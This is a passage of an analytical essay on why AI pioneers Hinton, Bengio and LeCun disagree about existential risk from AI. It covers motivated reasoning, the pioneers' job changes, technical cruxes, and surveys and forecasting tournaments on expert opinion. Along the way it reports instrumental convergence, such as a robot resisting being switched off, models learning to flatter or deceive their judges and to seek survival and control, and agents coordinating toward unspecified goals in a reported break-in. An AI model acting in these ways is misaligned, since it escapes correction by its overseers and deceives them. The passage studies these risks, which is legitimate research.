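Bengio wrote his 2023 essay partly to work out how "generally rational colleagues" who share humanist values could disagree so strongly. He uses himself as an example. In 2019 he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his own career, and went on feeling good about his research while "somehow looking the other way".

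Bengio thinks that most people want to see themselves as good, and that a positive self-image gives them the energy to work. The thought that their work may be greatly destructive is painful, so they brush it aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. This is motivated reasoning without a financial motive. Bengio adds that biases probably still affect him, and he asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. By 2026 he was saying the same of AI company staff, who in his view come to see their own organisations as inherently beneficial.

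Bengio's essay deserves some weight as evidence, because only he could report which thoughts he avoided, and he had little to gain by admitting publicly that he had ignored a danger in his own field. Hinton made a smaller admission of the same kind in 2023, when he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

But Bengio also gives an innocent reason for his earlier calm. The systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. A researcher with no wish to feel good about his work could have looked at the same systems in 2016 and reached the same conclusion. After changing his mind, that researcher would have to explain to himself why it took so long, and "I was looking away" is a natural answer even if he was simply surprised. If Ballantyne is right that biases usually leave no trace in consciousness,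 Bengio could not have observed his own bias and must have inferred it afterwards, as an outsider would.

His memory also differs a little from the record. In 2023 he recalled looking the other way on "misuse and catastrophic outcomes", but in 2016 he had told Knight that misuse was his main worry. He may have meant only catastrophic misuse. If not, he was more aware of the risk of misuse in 2016 than he later remembered.

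Bengio's account of his change of mind has also become more dramatic. In 2023 he wrote that his concern "gradually grew" over the winter and spring and that he "slowly shifted". AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* supports this, since in May of that year it still listed him with LeCun as not quite agreeing with Hinton. By January 2026 he was telling Sharon Goldman that he had shut out such thoughts until the matter "kind of exploded in my face thinking about my children". Both versions may be true, because he also mentioned a baby grandchild in 2023, but his main explanation has changed from chatbots to his family.

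A rough calculation shows how much evidence such a confession provides. Suppose a scientist whose calm came from wishful thinking would later confess to it half the time, and a scientist who had merely been wrong would make the same confession a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that wishful thinking explained the calm should move to about 67%, which is a useful update but far from proof.

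Bengio's actions are more informative than his explanation of them. His identity was as tied to AI in early 2023 as in 2019, yet he changed his mind within months of seeing strong evidence. A wish to feel good about his work may have delayed that change, but it did not prevent it. The same wish could also be influencing his new optimism, because he leads the organisation developing the remedy. 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) mentions critics who doubt that the remedy would work well in practice or arrive in time.

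Bengio's account shows that an eminent AI researcher can have a motive for staying calm, but not that every calm researcher is acting on it, so it would be a mistake to apply the account to LeCun. LeCun has his own psychological explanation of why people fear AI. He told Forlini that effective altruists at AI companies suffer from "paranoia" and that many people in AI safety have an agenda.

### Leaving Google and leaving Meta

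If material interest shaped what these men believed, their beliefs should have changed after they left their jobs, unless their next jobs gave them the same interests. If it shaped only what they said, only their public statements should have changed. Selection predicts that their opinions changed before they changed jobs, and sincere disposition predicts that their opinions did not change afterwards.

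Hinton's departure in May 2023 looks mostly like selection. He says he became worried while still at Google and then resigned. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his tweet that he left to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had "acted very responsibly". His job therefore seems to have restrained his speech but not his beliefs, which is a mild kind of strategic framing. He had never pretended that the work was harmless. According to AI Business, when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to quote Robert Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet".

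A less flattering possibility is that Hinton found it easier to accept that his industry was dangerous because he was about to retire and had less to lose. He was 75, and Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he gave his age as part of the reason for leaving. We can't rule this explanation out, because we know the order of events mainly from Hinton's own account.

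LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, after twelve years, and soon criticised the company openly. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he admitted that the published test results for Llama 4, Meta's main language model, had been misleading. Yet in October 2026 he was as dismissive of the danger from AI as ever, which counts against the idea that he had been repeating his employer's line.

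LeCun's continued calm about AI after leaving Meta does not show that his opinion is free of material interest, because he left one AI company to start another. Smith (2025) reported that the new firm, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, was in talks before its launch that would value it at about $3.5 billion. Meta would remain a partner, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Rules that slowed AI development could hurt AMI as well as Meta. There might be a 90% chance that LeCun's calm would survive such a move if it came from self-interest, and perhaps a 95% chance if it came from honest conviction. Those figures are so close that his consistency is almost no evidence for either explanation. A move from Meta to a full-time university post would have been a far better test.

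LeCun's new financial interest fits some of his other statements. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports that he predicted a "big bubble explosion" among AI companies while raising $1 billion for his own approach. But he was pursuing that approach at Meta before he had a financial interest in it.

Bengio provides the best comparison because he changed his mind in 2023 but remained a professor at the University of Montreal, so a new employer cannot explain his alarm. He did have some financial connection to the industry. Knight (2018) mentions in *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future* that he co-founded Element AI, a company that helped large businesses use AI, in 2016. Two years after he became alarmed, he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany gave it 300 million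 Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That money cannot have caused his earlier alarm, though it would make it more awkward for him to change his mind again.

### Whether language models can lead to human-level AI

Much of the split follows from two technical disagreements. One is about language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. LeCun thinks the industry's focus on them is leading to a "dead end" (NYU, *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry*, 2026). He wants to build what he calls world models, which would understand physics, remember and plan. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, also quotes his claim that AI improves gradually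 in many separate fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over.

Hinton rejects this. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises his reply that language models are quickly getting better at planning and modelling the world, and that failing at extremely difficult tasks is a poor reason to dismiss them. LeCun's exception for software is also a large one, because the stage Hinton fears next is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors, largely by writing software.

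This disagreement helps explain why ChatGPT shocked Bengio but not LeCun. Bengio thought AI mainly lacked deliberate reasoning, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply it. When ChatGPT appeared to reason, he concluded that few other obstacles remained. LeCun thinks AI mainly lacks an understanding of the physical world, which a machine that writes well does little to supply. Like Alice and Bob watching the chess game, the two men could reason correctly from the same result and reach different conclusions.

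### Whether designers can control an AI's goals

LeCun's doubts about language models can't be his whole reason for staying calm, because he is trying to build something more capable. If AMI succeeds, it will produce the kind of machine that worries Hinton and Bengio. He must therefore also believe that designers can control such a machine.

The three-way argument over this began in public before ChatGPT. In 2019 LeCun, Bengio, Russell and others debated it on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek certain other things, such as its own survival. Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a survival instinct.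 In a copy kept by Parlons Futur, Bengio presses LeCun to respond to Russell's point.

LeCun answers that people would design the goals sensibly. In a passage reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he argues that his preferred design, which he calls "objective-driven" AI, would have to pursue the goal people gave it and obey its safety rules "by construction". On this view, the coffee robot is just badly designed. Critics reply that somebody must still write safety rules that cover unforeseen situations, and that a very capable system would have more ways to satisfy the rules' wording while defeating their purpose.

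Bengio thinks current training methods give AI systems goals that nobody chose. He explains how in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, including survival. They then train it by trial and error, rewarding results they approve of. The people who judge those results can be flattered or deceived, so the model may learn to please them instead of doing what they intended. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a more capable model is more likely to find them. As a remedy, Bengio proposes a system he calls Scientist AI, which would make honest predictions about the world and have no goals of its own.

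Bengio and LeCun therefore agree that the leading companies are building AI in the wrong way. Both started organisations in 2025 to build it differently, LeCun by giving a machine the right goals and Bengio by designing a system whose core has no goals.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the gap these premises can produce. Suppose one researcher thinks there is an 80% chance of superhuman AI within twenty years, and a 30% chance that people would then lose control of it. His estimate of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Another puts the two chances at 30% and 1%, which gives 0.3%. The second researcher's estimate would rise to 0.8% if he adopted only the first one's timetable, and to 9% if he adopted only the first one's view of control. With these figures, control is the more important *crux*, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute.

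LeCun and Bengio explain the Hugging Face break-in differently, each in line with his own premises. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in a leaky test environment. Bengio writes that AI agents in the recent incidents worked together towards goals nobody had specified. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were similarly divided over the contained breakdown in Plous's experiment. But LeCun and Bengio disagree partly about facts, which investigators could check by comparing the agents' instructions with what the agents did.

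Their conclusions also depend on their values. Fortune quoted Bengio in 2025 as saying that even a 1% chance of an event as bad as extinction would be unacceptable. He could therefore accept a risk estimate far closer to LeCun's than to his own and still want strict limits on AI.

These premises explain most of the split without any psychology, but they don't explain why each man holds them. Psychology may play a part there, because each man's view of the problem makes his own research look like the solution. That could be bias, but people also choose to research what they believe is missing. Argument has done little to settle the disagreement. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* expresses doubt that the 2019 exchange changed anyone's mind significantly.

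### Three famous men as a sample

Three people are too few to show how common any of these causes is. Their views are also not independent, because they have influenced each other for decades. Bengio's essay repeats Hinton's argument about digital minds, so their two warnings are weaker evidence than if each man had found the danger separately. But Bengio did not simply defer to a senior colleague. Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) describe both Hinton and LeCun as his mentors, and he could not have followed both because they disagree.

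Nobody can also rerun their careers to test what shaped their views. Hinton, for example, grew older, left his job and encountered ChatGPT within a few months, and nobody knows what he would have concluded if only one of those things had happened.

The two-to-one majority for alarm that commentators often count among the three depends on who won the Turing Award. The majority would have gone the other way if Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, had won it instead of Bengio. Jordan, who works at a French public research institute, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term and that the alarm was doing serious harm.

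## Knowing the arguments: a survey of AI experts and a talk at Harvard

Many AI researchers know much less than Hinton, Bengio and LeCun about the case for fearing AI. If the information account is right, researchers who know the arguments should hold different views from those who don't, and people hearing them for the first time should change their minds the most. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared experts who knew the main ideas of AI safety with experts who did not, and found that those who knew more were more worried. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned an audience at Harvard before and after a talk about AI and human extinction. Before the talk, the people who knew more were no more worried than anyone else.

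### What AI experts know about AI safety

Severin Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10%, or 111 people, replied. He found most of the safety researchers in his sample through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four terms came from machine-learning courses. The other four came from the literature on AI safety, and the percentages show how many experts knew each one well or fairly well:

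- the *alignment problem* of getting AI to do what people intend (47%)
- *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people (23%)
- *instrumental convergence*, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot (21%)
- *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed (8%)

Of the experts, 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence and 63% had at most heard the name, so Field's abstract exaggerates their ignorance when it says that only 21% had "heard of" it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. 51% of the experts agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. And 43% had at most heard the name of empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing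 the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, though most people who train models rely on it.

### Nine statements and two outlooks

Field also asked the experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He based the statements on 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to arguments about existential risk. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

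| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
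| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

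Academics and industry researchers expected AIs to have self-preservation drives almost as much as safety researchers did, but were much more confident that people could turn off a badly behaved AI. So their calm doesn't seem to come from never having considered that an AI might want to survive.

Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. People can also think a danger deserves attention without worrying much about it. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers suggest existential risk is not their main concern.

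Field found that experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated, that people can always turn AIs off and that AGI should come soon. He calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". Experts with the opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected AIs to have self-preservation drives and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Experts who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn AIs off, with an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes, so they don't prove that experts form two camps.

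The least concerned experts were the least familiar with the safety terms. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

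A few safety researchers may have produced most of that correlation. All their averages in the table are whole numbers divided by seven, so only seven of them seem to have rated the statements, and Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people. If the seven averaged 3.5 for familiarity with instrumental convergence, on a scale from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged about 1.1, the seven alone would create a correlation of roughly 0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views. The gap over the off switch is harder to explain this way. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, which is still well below 41%, though the new figure would describe fewer than twenty people.

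Field also found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works.

### Four readings for the experts

Field's survey included a small experiment, which tests cause more directly than a correlation does. The experts rated the nine statements, each read one of four passages chosen at random, and then they rated the statements again. One passage was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the fears about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a general warning about technology, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentions neither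 AGI nor existential risk.

The experts became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the WIRED article. If experts were calm only because they hadn't encountered the arguments, Russell's excerpt should have had some effect. Field thinks the result shows that the two outlooks are robust, and that people may be defensive about their beliefs.

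The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, the difference between two passages would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would be a very large effect for less than five minutes of reading. Someone who has never studied AI safety would also need more than one excerpt to catch up.

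Some experts' written comments suggest that they understood the arguments but disagreed with them. One expert objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. By that logic, the expert wrote, transistors would keep shrinking until they were smaller than the Planck length, a distance far smaller than any particle.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. One was that language models may be better able to understand human values than earlier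 kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that outsiders do little to restrain AI companies. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound larger than it was, because the median moved by one answer option and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered theirs, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

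People who had heard less about the subject beforehand moved more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all.

| Heard before the talk | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

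The fall among the experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the point about language models more persuasive, but two people could have changed their answers for many reasons.

Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 for the overall shift. It compares the best-fitting hypothesis, that 29 out of every 35 people who move go up, with the hypothesis that they are equally likely to go up or down. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio doesn't help explain it, because people would have moved up whether Soares convinced them with arguments or merely impressed them.

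### Familiarity as a cause or a result of concern

Among the people at the Harvard talk, familiarity with AI safety had no significant relation to starting estimates. If learning about AI safety makes people worry, as Field's survey seems to suggest, those who had already heard a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. By the end of the evening, the people who had known least gave the highest estimates, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey.

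This result fits poorly with a simple version of the information account. In the earlier example, hearing the arguments for danger brought Mira up to Tom's estimate, but the Harvard newcomers started at about the same level as the well-informed and ended above them. The well-informed may have known counterarguments that the newcomers hadn't heard, in which case the newcomers' estimates should fall again as they learn more.

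The conflict may also come from who took part. People who have heard little about AI are unlikely to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unless they are already uneasy, whereas an expert might come out of professional interest. The audience was unusual, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of only 5%. Suppose most newcomers would say 10% and most well-informed people would say 50%. If the only newcomers who attend are the few who would say 50%, the two groups will give the same typical answer when they arrive, even though better-informed people are more concerned in the population as a whole.

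In Field's survey, concern may have led to familiarity with safety concepts. A researcher who finds the danger plausible has more reason to read about scalable oversight than one who finds it silly. People who are already worried also apply for safety fellowships, where they learn the vocabulary. Field recruited most of his safety researchers from a fellowship, which partly built the link between familiarity and concern into his sample. He also accepts that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

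The two studies also measured familiarity differently. Field asked about named concepts, while Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard about the arguments for existential risk. Kestin and Soares asked this only after the event, when an hour with Soares might have changed what people meant by "a great deal". Both studies relied on people's own ratings, which may be a poor guide to what they know. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for caution, found that adults who scored high on knowledge of current AI were more likely to support strong regulation. Adults who merely claimed expertise or experience tended to hold the same views as low scorers.

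### Learning from a speaker or agreeing with him

The newcomers' larger shift fits the information account, but newcomers would also move most if people wanted to agree with the speaker. Someone without a settled opinion who has just listened to a confident author for an hour may give the answer the author would like, out of politeness or because they assume he must know. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that the anonymous survey reduced it but could not remove it.

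The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But people who had simply adopted a confident speaker's opinion would probably also feel surer. Soares co-wrote the paper, so he was helping to judge the effect of his own talk. Nothing suggests that he distorted the results, and he and Kestin describe many of the weaknesses themselves, but a researcher with no stake in the book might have been slower to interpret the change as learning.

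Trusting an expert can be reasonable, and Goldman's novice has little choice but to do so. But if the newcomers relied on Soares's authority, they learned his conclusion rather than his reasons, and they might have moved just as far the other way if LeCun had given the talk.

The study also had no control group of people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk, so we can't tell how much answers would have changed anyway. In one experiment, *Just the Facts* (2026) used a control group to measure how much discussing a conspiracy theory with an AI weakened people's belief in it. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale among those who discussed the theory and by 1.4 points in the control group, so the discussion caused nearly all of the change. A single written reply from the AI had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, which suggests that the AI didn't need to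 build rapport to change people's minds.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a poll in which about 500 Americans were each shown one of eleven arguments that AI might threaten humanity. One was a fake, included as a control, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average. In a smaller early round, which placed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. AI Impacts calls the poll casual, but it shows that people can change their answers without having been persuaded of anything, and that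 a few lines of rebuttal may lead people to lower their estimates instead of raising them.

### Which arguments get developed

Someone who studied every published argument about AI risk could still be misled, because people have worked harder on some arguments than on others. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in a post explaining his unease about very high estimates of the risk, says that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

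One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of the faith. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents, so even a fair-minded visitor will find the believers better prepared. People who think AI risk is nonsense tend to "bounce off", in the forecaster's words, and do something else. An engineer or neuroscientist who had done so would probably give weak reasons if asked, and the worried side would have good replies, but her reasons might be much stronger if she had to spend years on them. The forecaster added that such an imbalance doesn't make a view wrong, because defenders of evolution were also better prepared than creationists.

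An example with invented numbers shows how far this could mislead a careful reader. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and each one doubles or halves the odds of catastrophe. Someone who knew all twenty would end up with the odds she started with. But suppose the worried community has found eight of its ten arguments, and the sceptics, working in their spare time, have found three. A reader who starts at 50% and weighs all eleven correctly will reach odds of 32:1, or 97%. To avoid this, she would have to estimate how many arguments nobody has looked for, which is very hard.

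Sempere also notices that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspects social pressure. He still takes the danger seriously, and puts the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%. Defenders of higher estimates can reply that the debate has gone on so long that both sides have probably found most of the important points. They can add that in most other places, social pressure discourages people from taking extinction seriously.

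This kind of selection affects how we should read Field's survey, because he took his four safety concepts from reviews of safety research. His scale therefore measures how much people have read of one side's work. A sceptic who had thought about the subject for years but read mostly other sceptics could score close to zero.

People can also become more hopeful after learning about AI. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta, which makes chatbots, brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should behave. Participants received the pros and cons of each proposal and put questions to competing experts. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8% to 54.4%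 in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, calls the shift "especially notable among those previously unfamiliar with AI" in the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

Newcomers became more worried at Harvard and more hopeful in the Stanford discussions. The two groups discussed different questions, so both may have responded sensibly to what they heard. But the contrast suggests that newcomers' opinions depend heavily on who chooses the subject.

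### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would start with people who had not chosen the subject and assign them to four groups at random. One group would hear the strongest case that AI is dangerous, another the strongest case that it isn't, a third both cases in random order, and the fourth a talk about something else. The speakers on both sides would get several months and equal funding to prepare, to make up for the shortage of well-developed sceptical arguments. The researchers would measure the participants' knowledge before the talks and check afterwards whether they could explain the arguments. Someone with no connection to the speakers would ask the participants for their estimates straight after the talks and again six months later.

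If people respond to arguments, those who hear both sides should reach similar estimates whichever side speaks last. Those who understood the arguments best should change their estimates most, and the changes should largely last. If people mainly want to agree with the speaker, the last speaker should influence them more, and their estimates should drift back after he leaves. That drift would not be conclusive, since people also forget good arguments. If people differ because of their priors, hearing both sides may change their estimates, but the gaps between people should remain.

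The groups would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If people's changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and the researchers want to detect a 5-point difference, they need 16 × (15/5)², or 144 people in each group. They would have to recruit more at the start, because some would not return after six months.

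No published experiment seems to combine all these features. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest in its use of random assignment. It reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. On a five-point scale, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale, the effect was too uncertain to rely on. The results suggest that information can make people a little more concerned even when they didn't look for it. But a headline contains very little argument, and each person took part only once, so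 the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted.

Another Stanford project went into much more depth. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes discussions in October 2025 among 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care, so the project did not test arguments about extinction. Both projects recruited members of the public. People who have studied AI risk for years have already heard most of what a speaker could tell them in an evening. Researchers have to get informed opponents to argue with each other for much longer to find out whether arguments can still change their views.

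## Forecasters and AI experts who argued for eight weeks

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects in which informed opponents argued about AI for weeks. One side was mostly *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurately forecasting short-term world events, and the other was people who study AI and its risks. If the two sides disagreed because they knew different things, weeks of argument should have brought them much closer together.

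### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The first project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters worked through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded them for accurate predictions and for giving reasons that made others' predictions more accurate.

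The two groups still ended far apart, and neither persuaded the other of much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates for extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war and disease, but the difference was much larger for AI. The groups often agreed about the next few years.

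Critics doubted that the tournament was a fair test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never been properly exposed to the arguments about extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might work on robot arms. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion dwindled over the months. The institute designed its second project partly to address these criticisms.

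### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The second project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

The organisers chose eleven sceptics who had put the probability of extinction caused by AI below 1% in the tournament and whose written reasons had stood out. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, the organisers sought eleven people who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew a lot about AI. Several people in this group also had strong forecasting records.

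Participants argued on a private forum and held a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. The organisers paid them by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had extra reading on the case for worry, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

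Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The term meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
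| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move as a group in either direction. Five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered them. One of the five moved from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because they decided that an AI might have no connection with humans.

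Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, when GPT-4 had just come out. Another had learned that early humans were less deadly to related species than the participant had thought, a fifth now gave more weight to an AI that takes power without wiping people out, and the sixth gave no reason. The gap between the medians therefore shrank by about five points, and a good part of that had little to do with what the sceptics said.

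### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible reasons for the remaining gap. The first, suggested by critics, was that the two sides had not engaged with each other. At the end of the project, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the case for low risk much as the sceptics did. Both groups listed the arguments that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics stated the case for high risk equally well, including the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the commercial pressure to be careless.

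Some misunderstanding probably remained. Three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic with the concerned group. A few people complained that their opponents had the facts wrong. People may also be able to summarise an argument without taking it seriously. Bengio says he understood Stuart Russell's warning in 2019 but went on with his work as before.

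Still, this result counts against the information account. The sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the worried group and read more of the opposing case than the worried group did. If Sempere is right that the worried community has developed its arguments more fully, that reading should have made the sceptics more worried, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The Harvard newcomers changed their views much more in one evening, but they had heard far less of the debate beforehand and had less practice at forecasting.

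### What could change their minds by 2030

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. To test this, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that could happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four more. They estimated how likely each event was and how dangerous they would think AI was if it happened.

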